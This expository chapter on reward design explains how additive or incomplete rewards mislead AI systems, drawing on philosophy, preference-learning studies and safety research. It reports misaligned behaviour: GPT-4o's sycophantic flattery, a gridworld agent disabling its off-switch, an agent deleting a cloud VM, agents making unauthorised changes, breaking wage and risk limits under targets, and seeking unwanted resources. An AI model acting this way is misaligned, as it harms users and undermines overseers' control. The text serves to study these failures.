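Two goods are complements if having one makes the other more valuable. For example, a left or right shoe alone might be worth nothing to someone, while the pair is worth 10 points. Two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable. At breakfast, coffee might be worth 8 points and tea 7, but both together only 9.

An additive model of these preferences has a starting value and adds a fixed amount for each item. The table shows the best additive fit to the true utilities, measured by squared error over the four combinations.

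| Combination | True utility | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| No shoes | 0 | −2.5 |
| Left shoe only | 0 | 2.5 |
| Right shoe only | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both shoes | 10 | 7.5 |
| No drink | 0 | 1.5 |
| Coffee only | 8 | 6.5 |
| Tea only | 7 | 5.5 |
| Both drinks | 9 | 10.5 |

A left shoe adds 10 points with the right shoe and nothing without it, so the closest additive model gives it 5. Coffee adds 8 points without tea and 2 with it, so it also gets 5, while tea gets 4.

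Suppose a shop sells shoes singly, and the left one costs the equivalent of 2 points and the right one 7. The pair is worth buying, because it gives 10 points for 9. But an assistant that relies on the sum values each shoe at 5, so it buys only the left one, and the user pays 2 points for a useless shoe. The same assistant buys both drinks if each costs 3 points, which leaves the user with 9 − 6 = 3 points, whereas coffee alone would have given 8 − 3 = 5.

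The size of the error depends on the interaction between the two items:

u(both) + u(neither) − u(first only) − u(second only).

This is zero if utility is additive. It is 10 for the shoes and −6 for the drinks, and in each case the closest sum is off by a quarter of its size on every combination. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the error. The estimates also depend on which combinations the data contain. If every user in the data already owned a right shoe, the learner would value a left shoe at 10 points and recommend it to people who have no right shoe.

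Both sets of preferences are monotone, so dominance pairs wouldn't expose the problem. Ranking the four drink combinations wouldn't expose it either, because the sum ranks them correctly. The shoes are a harder case because no sum can rank them correctly. If a lone shoe is worth no more than no shoes, a sum must give each shoe a value of zero, and the pair would then be worth nothing too.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

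Moral philosophers face the same problem when they try to isolate one factor by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. James Rachels used this method in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts his example. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that other factors must explain why typical killings are worse than typical cases of letting die.

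Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that this doesn't follow. The argument requires that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this to the assumption that an act's moral status is the "net balance or sum" of separate effects, one from each factor. If that were true, a factor would contribute the same amount everywhere, and one well-chosen pair would be enough to measure it. Otherwise, the pair shows only what the factor contributes in that setting. Perhaps Smith and Jones are equally bad because a plan to murder a child already makes their conduct about as bad as it can be. Killing could still matter a great deal in cases without such a plan.

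Kagan argues that a different pair of cases can give the opposite verdict. Many people would think it much worse to push a stranger into a river to reach an appointment on time than to walk past a drowning stranger for the same reason. If one pair could settle the question, the bath cases would prove that killing is no worse than letting die, and the river cases would prove that it is. Kagan also asks why moral factors should add up rather than, for example, multiply. A factor that doubled an act's badness would add 1 point to an act with a badness of 1 and 50 points to one with a badness of 50.

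A designer who asks about portion size with "everything else equal" is making the same kind of comparison. The answer shows what a larger portion is worth at particular levels of protein and variety. In the shoe example, comparing a left shoe with no shoes suggests left shoes are worthless, while comparing a pair with a right shoe alone suggests they are worth 10 points.

### Can a sum be rescued?

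Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, defends additivity by arguing that objections like Kagan's apply only to a naive version of it. The naive version holds that the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. This can't be right, because "X and X" is just X, so the value of X would have to be twice itself. The only number that is twice itself is zero, and nothing would have any value. The mistake is to count the overlap between X and Y twice. Brown's corrected rule adds only the part of Y that X doesn't already contain:

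v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

Brown applies this to a view associated with Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Naive additivity rules this out, because happiness would have to add the same amount in both cases. The corrected rule allows it. Its smallest parts are claims that exclude exactly one of the four possible situations, such as "this person is not both vicious and happy". Brown's formula gives these parts the following values:

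| Situation | Its value | Value of excluding only this situation |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 4 |

Saying that someone is virtuous and happy excludes the other three situations, and the values of excluding them add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The other rows work the same way. Brown proves that such values exist for any set of situations, however strongly the factors interact.

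This defence is of little use to a preference learner. There are as many parts as situations, so the learner would have to find 1,024 values for the meal planner's 1,024 plans and would save no questions. Brown also limits the defence to parts that can't exist on their own. A claim that excludes one situation can be true only because some more specific claim is true, so its value has no practical importance. A knife can exist without a fork, and half a painting without the other half. Brown considers additivity a substantial and implausible assumption for such objects, which clearly include shoes.

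A designer could defend additivity on more practical grounds. If interactions are weak, or rarely affect the choices people face, a sum may predict those choices well even though value is not additive. The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues gives this some support, since none of the language-model methods tested was more accurate than linear utilities.

### Rules of thumb in kidney allocation

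For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out whether people weigh factors and add them up when deciding who should receive a donor kidney. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee, made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasoning. Six attributes described each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependents and the time spent on the waiting list.

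Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One saw dependents as "more binary": having any mattered, but the number did not. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. In difficult cases, some gave each patient points for favourable attributes and compared the totals, while others based their decision on a single important attribute.

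A threshold on one attribute is compatible with additivity, although Keswani and colleagues treat thresholds as evidence against it. An additive function can give a patient 0 points for no dependents and 1 point for any other number, though a linear function cannot. Interactions between attributes are a more serious problem for additivity, and some participants described them. Two said that a patient's children should count only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which suggests that the children are too.

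Ignoring small differences can be worse still. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

B beats A because the years are close and B has more dependents, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a gap of six years is no longer close. No utility function, additive or otherwise, can represent these choices, since it would have to rate B above A, C above B and A above C. Three choices per person are too few to show whether anyone would make choices that form a cycle like this.

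The interviews also offer some support for weighted sums. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five decision strategies, many chose "assign weights and add them up" as closest to their own. Participants could say which attributes mattered more, but not by how much. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether an attribute was relevant, so some of the preferences a learner would fit were still forming.

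People's explanations may not match what drives their choices, so it helps to compare how well different models predict those choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that applies a learned rule, such as a threshold, to each attribute and then adds the results. It allows for interactions, because the rule for one attribute can depend on the level of another. The researchers fitted the model to each person separately, using 70 per cent of the person's choices between kidney patients, and tested it on the rest. They compared it with several alternatives, including logistic regression, which assumes a linear sum.

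| Model | 15 participants, first study | 40 participants, second study | 5 simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Rules, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The simulated decision-makers followed rules of thumb taken from the interviews. One rule gave a patient a point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years. The new model predicted their choices better, but the researchers had switched off its interactions between attributes for this test, so its advantage came from capturing thresholds and curves within single attributes.

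The two models predicted real people's choices almost equally well. One participant's fitted model contained a clear interaction, in which years of life affected the choice only when the patient had no dependents. But it predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices and the linear model predicted 76 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated tests. These results support the practical defence of sums, at least for choices like those in the studies. They don't show that the linear model would do well on patients chosen to make the interaction matter, or that it gives the right reasons. Cousins and colleagues argue that the reasons matter in medicine, where people expect a system to justify its decisions.

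### A painful trial with a better ending

Preference learners usually assume that people compare sequences of events by adding up the value of each moment. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested a case where this assumption clearly predicts a preference for the shorter sequence. Participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most participants still found the extra 30 seconds painful, but distinctly less so. When participants later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the longer one.

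Suppose the pain is 8 points per second for the first minute, then falls steadily to 6 over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. The short trial contains 60 × 8 = 480 points of pain and the long one 480 + 30 × 7 = 690. The short trial is better under any sum that counts each painful second as bad. Kahneman and colleagues connect the result with other evidence that duration has little effect on how people remember unpleasant experiences, and that the worst and final moments often have the most effect. If people average the pain at those two moments, the short trial scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 6)/2 = 7, so the long one seems less bad.

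A learner that assumes a trial's value is the sum of the values of its moments would infer from this choice that the last 30 seconds have positive value, because the first 60 seconds are the same in both trials and cancel out. It would then predict that the participant would choose half a minute in painfully cold water over no cold water at all.

It is less clear what a system should do for someone who chooses this way. The participant may care about how an experience ends, or may have remembered the longer trial as less painful than it was. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if a milder ending would lead patients to judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma for doctors. The problem remains for a preference learner, which has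 to treat the choice either as evidence of what the person wants or as a mistake, because the choice alone doesn't show which it is.

### Summed reward or regret

People may also judge a sequence by how good the decisions in it were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare clips of behaviour by regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

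regret = best total from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total from the end).

Suppose a delivery driver loses 1 point for every street driven and gains 50 on arrival. In clip A the driver starts four streets away and drives three streets towards the destination. In clip B the driver starts at the same place but drives three streets in the wrong direction. In clip C the driver starts one street away, makes a pointless detour of two streets, and then arrives.

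| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 46 | 49 | 0 |
| B | −3 | 46 | 43 | 6 |
| C | 47 | 49 | 0 | 2 |

A and B have the same summed reward, so a person who went by the sum would pick either with equal probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model with regret instead, a person would pick A over B more than 99 per cent of the time. The two predictions differ most for A and C. A person who went by summed reward would almost always pick C, where the driver happened to start near the destination, while a person who went by regret would pick A with 88 per cent probability.

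Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of short clips from a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned under the regret model produced behaviour better aligned with what people wanted. They also prove that if people do choose by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward equivalent to the true one, whereas the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings. For example, if all clips have the same length, adding 2 points to every street changes no comparison of sums. But it turns a penalty of 1 point per street into a gain of 1, and a driver trained on that reward would do best to keep driving and never arrive.

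The test used a simple task with clear rules, where people could see what the driver should have done. In a more complicated task, they may not know the best course, and the learner has to estimate it too. Regret doesn't explain the cold-water result either, since the best course is to take the hand out of the painful water, and keeping it in longer moves further from that.

Later work suggests that the right model depends partly on how the question is asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried showing people the quantities a model uses, training them to follow the model, and changing the wording of the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the intended model.

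Regret is also a sum over steps, but of shortfalls instead of rewards. Each street in clip B adds 2 points of regret, one for driving it and one for driving back, which gives the total of 6. A learner that models choices with summed rewards can therefore fit these choices perfectly by assigning a "reward" of −2 to each street in the wrong direction and 0 to each street in the right one. This produces good driving as long as the destination stays the same. If the destination changes, the learned reward still penalises driving away from the old one.

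### Reward signals that looked good separately

Developers of language models often combine several reward signals, and the combination can change a model's behaviour in ways that no single signal would. OpenAI suggested that something like this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

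OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates on a weighted mix of signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believes they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

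A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 points more than a flattering one on the original reward, and each of two changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 1.2. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.8. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.4. Because training favours whichever answer has the higher total, the two changes together can shift behaviour towards flattery when neither would alone, even though their effects on the score are additive.

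OpenAI hasn't shown that this is what happened. Its account includes no experiment that tests the changes separately. One change could have been mainly responsible, and in its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI emphasised that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company also says it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. It's also possible that each change added a little sycophancy and only the total was large enough to notice, in which case the effects would have been additive.

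Distinguishing these explanations for three changes would take eight trained versions of the model, each tested for sycophancy: one with no changes, three with one change each, three with two, and one with all three. OpenAI evaluated the combined update before release, and both its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but testing the combination wasn't enough to reveal the problem because none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

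## When the reward leaves something out: side effects

An additive reward can fail even when every listed attribute has the right weight, because it gives every unlisted attribute a weight of zero. The meal planner's list doesn't include salt, so its reward is in effect the sum of the five listed contributions plus 0 × salt.

Suppose the user has high blood pressure, and a jar of ready-made sauce would save ten minutes but triple the salt in a dinner. The planner's reward counts time but not salt, so it chooses the jar, and would do so even to save ten seconds. An optimiser will accept any change in a zero-weight attribute for any gain, however small, in an attribute that counts. The extra salt is a side effect, a change to something the user cares about that the proxy reward leaves out. The same is true of any reward computed only from the listed attributes, whether or not it is a sum.

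Even careful designers leave things out of a reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it has no terms for rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't think of everything, because drafting is expensive, and because courts can't verify some things. Reward designers leave gaps for similar reasons, including that nobody knows how to measure some of what they want. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in a contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can draw on them too.

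### A model of missing attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm an incomplete reward can do. A person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot receives a proxy reward that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Each attribute has a minimum value. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so raising one far enough means lowering another. The robot changes the world continuously and pushes the proxy towards its highest achievable value.

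In this model, the person's utility rises strictly with every attribute, and the proxy rises strictly with every attribute it includes. Monotonicity and non-satiation therefore both hold for the person, and any harm comes from the proxy covering only some of the attributes.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a listed attribute, and get a higher proxy reward, so the state would not be final. The theorem doesn't prove that the person is worse off, since the gains in the listed attributes may be worth more than the losses.

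The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss is certain and has no limit. For every utility level u, however low, the set of achievable states worth at least u to the person must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within the set. If this holds, optimising any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings utility down to u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

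The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy reward among those with utility at least u, which exists by compactness. From there the robot can again lower an unlisted attribute and raise a listed one, which increases the proxy reward further. Every state with a higher proxy reward than the starting state must have utility below u, so a robot that keeps improving the proxy must end up among these states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails for some u, a robot can optimise some incomplete proxy for ever while utility keeps returning to at least u.

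A small example shows how the loss can grow without limit. Suppose utility is A + B, the resource limit is 2^A + 2^B ≤ 16, and the proxy is A alone. The world starts at A = B = 3, with a utility of 6. If the floor for B is 0, the robot raises A to 3.91 and utility falls to 3.91. If the floor is −10, A reaches almost 4 and utility falls to about −6. Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the robot gain another 0.09 points of A while B falls by another 10 points.

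### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and because users' attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer uses A + B as the proxy.

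Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). If it raises A and B together and lowers C and D together, it passes through these states:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete proxy works well for the first half of the process, and utility reaches 20, the highest value the limit allows. After that, the proxy reward keeps rising while utility falls. In the final step, the designer gains 0.14 points of revenue and engagement but loses 2 points of diversity and well-being.

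The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the extra utility from spending a little more of the resource on an attribute. Here it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 0.5 for A and B and only 0.07 for C and D, so moving resources from C and D to A and B raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and any further transfer lowers utility.

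### Which assumptions matter

With a floor of zero, an incomplete proxy doesn't always leave the designer worse off. The outcome depends on how many attributes it includes:

| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20 |

A proxy with three attributes would help a designer who starts at 16 but harm one who starts at 18. The loss can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if an attribute can become very bad, which is plausible for a person's health but less so for the variety of their dinners.

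The shared limit also matters, because the system would gain nothing by reducing diversity and well-being if they didn't compete with revenue for users' attention. A limit on resources can also give a system a reason to acquire more of them. The second theorem holds for any continuous, increasing utility that meets the compactness condition, so additivity isn't necessary.

The harm also requires the robot to keep optimizing the same proxy until the end. A designer who stopped the recommender at (5, 5, 5, 5) would get the best possible result, but only by noticing that something missing from the proxy had started to matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can do this systematically by regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Each update improves the outcome if the robot moves slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources.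 If it could waste resources, the robot could destroy diversity for almost no gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to make the robot keep every unlisted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but no gain may be possible. In the recommender example, fixing C and D at 7 leaves A and B with a limit of A² + B² ≤ 2, which they already reach. Combining the two remedies works better. If the person repeatedly lists only the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the others fixed, the world converges to the best achievable state, provided that returns diminish and raising an attribute doesn't free up resources. But at each update the person has to know how much every attribute matters, including any left out because they were too hard to measure.

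### Penalties for side effects

In practice a robot can't hold constant attributes that nobody has listed. Around 2017 to 2020, researchers tried to approximate this by penalising large changes of any kind. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

reward = specified reward − λ × (distance from a baseline state).

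The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the weight λ.

A well-known version is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The agent's reward is then

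R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where R is the specified reward, "nothing" means taking no action, and the sums run over all the auxiliary rewards. Suppose there are two of these, and doing nothing would leave attainable totals of 10 and 6. If smashing a vase reduces the first total to 6 and leaves the second unchanged, the penalty is λ × 4/16. With λ = 0.67, that is 0.17.

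The auxiliary rewards can be random, because an irreversible change such as breaking a vase makes many goals harder to achieve. The researchers hope protecting the ability to pursue random goals will also protect the ability to pursue the right one, which nobody has written down.

They tested this in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves between squares. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushed a crate into a corner from which the agent couldn't retrieve it. In another, the shortest path ran into a person. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of the five worlds. An agent with the full penalty, using 30 random auxiliary rewards, avoided it in all five. In further tests, five auxiliary rewards were enough.

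Some changes to the penalty made the agent fail. One test rewarded it for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When the penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, the intact vase counted as a side effect, because it would otherwise have broken. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed this. When the penalty counted only decreases in the agent's abilities, the agent disabled its off-switch, because staying on didn't reduce its ability to do anything.

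Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car will probably crash if its driver does nothing on a motorway. They also argue that an agent should sometimes undo its own actions. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it when it leaves, but a baseline that removes every incentive to undo earlier actions also removes the incentive to close the door.

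These gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent gets points for creating or removing certain patterns, and causes side effects when it disturbs green patterns that the reward ignores. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single auxiliary reward that a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

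| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | Higher | 28% as many |
| Create patterns, with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, but by very different amounts. It did best in the first task, which the researchers had also used to tune their settings. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state left fewer side effects in some tasks, but with it the agent usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

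### Too little weight or too much

A penalty is one more term in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. To see how λ affects the result, suppose that the recommender has a penalty that measures changes in diversity and well-being perfectly:

reward = A + B − λ × (|C − 7| + |D − 7|).

| λ | A and B, each | C and D, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.2 | 6.93 | 1.39 | 16.6 |
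| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 6.71 | 17.9 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 7 | 16 |

If λ is too small, the system still sacrifices most of the diversity and well-being, and if it is too large, the system does nothing. The best value is 1 because each point of diversity or well-being is worth one point of utility, so the designer has to know what the missing attributes are worth to set the penalty correctly. The right λ also depends on the scale of the task reward. If the designer doubled the reward for A and B and left λ at 1, the system would behave as if λ were 0.5, and utility would be 19.0 instead of 20.

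Both errors appeared in the experiments. In the gridworld with the crate, side effects returned when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never entered the goal square in worlds where doing so ended the episode. Ending the episode made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty was λ and the agent's total for reaching the goal was 1 − λ, which is negative. In SafeLife, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

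In a real environment there may be no good value between these extremes. Lindner and colleagues observe that in a chaotic world almost any action changes a great deal, including the details of the weather. A penalty that treats all change alike must either prevent ordinary actions or be so weak that it permits serious harm. To avoid this, the penalty would have to distinguish a slightly different breeze from a hurricane, which requires some information about what people value.

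### Preferences in the state of the world

The system's surroundings may already contain some of this information. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

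Suppose that a person who didn't care about the vase would have a one-half chance of breaking it each time they walked through the room, and that a person who cared would never break it. After five walks, the vase would still be intact with probability 1/32 if the person didn't care, and with certainty if they did. A robot that initially considered the two equally likely and then found the vase intact should be 97 per cent confident that the person cares. A carpet would look the same whether or not the person minded people walking on it, so the robot couldn't learn this preference from the carpet's condition.

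The algorithm applies this reasoning to a range of possible rewards. It accounts for all the ways a person, Alice, could have acted before the robot arrived, and finds the reward that makes the observed state most probable. It then adds this reward to the specified one, with a weight the designer has to choose.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared its algorithm with two penalties in small simulated worlds. All three methods protected a vase on the way to a door. In a room with a moving toy train, a penalty on any change from the initial state made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in the same position. The algorithm left the train alone. It also inferred from a basket of apples that Alice wanted apples picked, which neither penalty could do because a penalty only discourages change.

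The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would then have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and walked through the vase. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and it avoided breaking it.

The method also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the robot assumes 100 steps when there were far fewer, it infers from two apples in the basket that she hardly wants any. The same mistake makes an intact vase stronger evidence that she cares about it. Some inferences are ambiguous even with the right number of steps. In one test a battery was missing and the toy train was running, and the algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries.

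A more basic limitation is that the researchers gave the robot a model of its world and a list of features, including the number of broken vases. The algorithm can infer a nonzero weight for a listed feature, but it can't add a feature that nobody thought of. It can also miss things that people value but did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

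### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents now work with real files, messages and accounts, so their side effects are no longer confined to simulations. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during tests on Microsoft's cloud service Azure and couldn't undo the deletion.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make changes that the user hasn't authorised. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a related internal ticket. A program compared every change with a list of permitted ones. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks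 (86 and 91 per cent).

Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent guessed when it should have asked a question. In the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes the task but also does something extra. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes regardless of harm, so an unnecessary comment counts as much as a message to the wrong customer. Telling three of the models to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Increasing λ involves a similar trade-off between avoiding side effects and completing tasks.

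*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when a target omits something important. Its benchmark, Econ-SafeBench, has 828 cases that put agents in roles such as managing a portfolio or setting wages, where a performance goal can conflict with a legal or ethical constraint. The cases differ in where the pressure to break the constraint comes from. In some the user asks for a violation, in others a third party such as a manager pushes for one, and in the rest the agent has only its performance goal.

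All eight models broke some constraints, in 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of the cases where they acted. When they had only a performance goal, the rates were 10.1 to 29.5 per cent. One constraint limited how much of a portfolio could go into one risky asset. No model broke this limit when the user explicitly asked it to, but when the agent only had a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the limit in 92 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94 per cent. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 did so in only 2 per cent.

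This pattern was reversed in the benchmark's minimum-wage case, where violation rates were 0 to 25 per cent when the agent had only a cost target and 44 to 100 per cent when the user asked for an illegal wage. Across all the cases, six of the eight models broke constraints more often when the user asked them to. A test that uses only harmful requests would therefore catch many failures but almost completely miss the failure in the portfolio case.

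Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods and made the target harder after every ten, while a control group kept the original target. In the portfolio task, no agent broke the limit in the first ten periods. Once the target was too high to reach legally, the average violation rate rose to 87.5 per cent, while the control group stayed at zero. In the wage task, the final target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in at least 47 per cent of the final decisions, and the other three never did. In a delivery pricing task, harder targets made no difference for seven of the eight models.

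The control group shows that the harder targets caused the violations. Ling and colleagues attribute this to sustained pressure, but the violations began only when the target became impossible to meet within the rules, so a single impossible target might have had the same effect. The agents also differ from the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because they were given their targets in a prompt, not trained on them as rewards, and in the wage task the prompt stated the legal minimum wage. The three models that kept paying the minimum evidently gave the law some weight even though it wasn't part of the target.

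## When the reward has no ceiling: resource acquisition

A recommender that maximises A + B under the limit A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 can reach at most 14.1. If it captures more of its users' attention, for example by sending notifications at night, and so raises the limit to 400, it can reach 28.3. Each further increase in the limit raises the achievable proxy reward again, so the system has an incentive to keep acquiring resources, as well as to divert them from C and D, the attributes its reward leaves out.

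### Two claims about wanting more

A system whose learned reward never stops rising has a reason to gather ever more resources, whether or not people want ever more of them. The evidence on what people want is mixed, since researchers still disagree about whether happiness levels off at high incomes.

Suppose a user gains 1 point for every £10 saved per week, up to £50. The assistant's queries covered only plans that save up to £40, so a linear reward of 0.1 points per pound fits every answer. The assistant discovers that it could make £500 a week by buying groceries in bulk on the user's credit card and reselling them. Its learned reward for this is 50, while the user's utility is 5, the same as for saving £50. The assistant therefore has a reason to pursue money that this user doesn't want. If the user wanted unlimited savings but the learned reward levelled off at £50, the assistant would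 gain nothing by making more.

Non-satiation gives a system an incentive to acquire resources only if it can turn them into reward without giving up more reward than it gains. If the assistant's reward rises without limit as variety increases, it has no use for money unless money buys variety. Most of the debate concerns money and computing power because they are useful for so many purposes.

People's answers can also make a resource look valuable in itself when they want it only for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward meant to express people's ends can lead to very poor results if it gives even slight weight to their means. For example, suppose an assistant can keep £10 or spend it on a better dinner, worth 0.8 points to the user. Because the user has shown a preference for saving, the learner has added 0.01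 points per evening for every pound in the account. Keeping the £10 earns 0.1 points every evening, which matches the value of the dinner after eight evenings. An assistant that plans months ahead will therefore keep the money almost every time. The user will eat poor dinners while the account grows, although they wanted the money only to pay for dinners.

### Why most rewards favour open options

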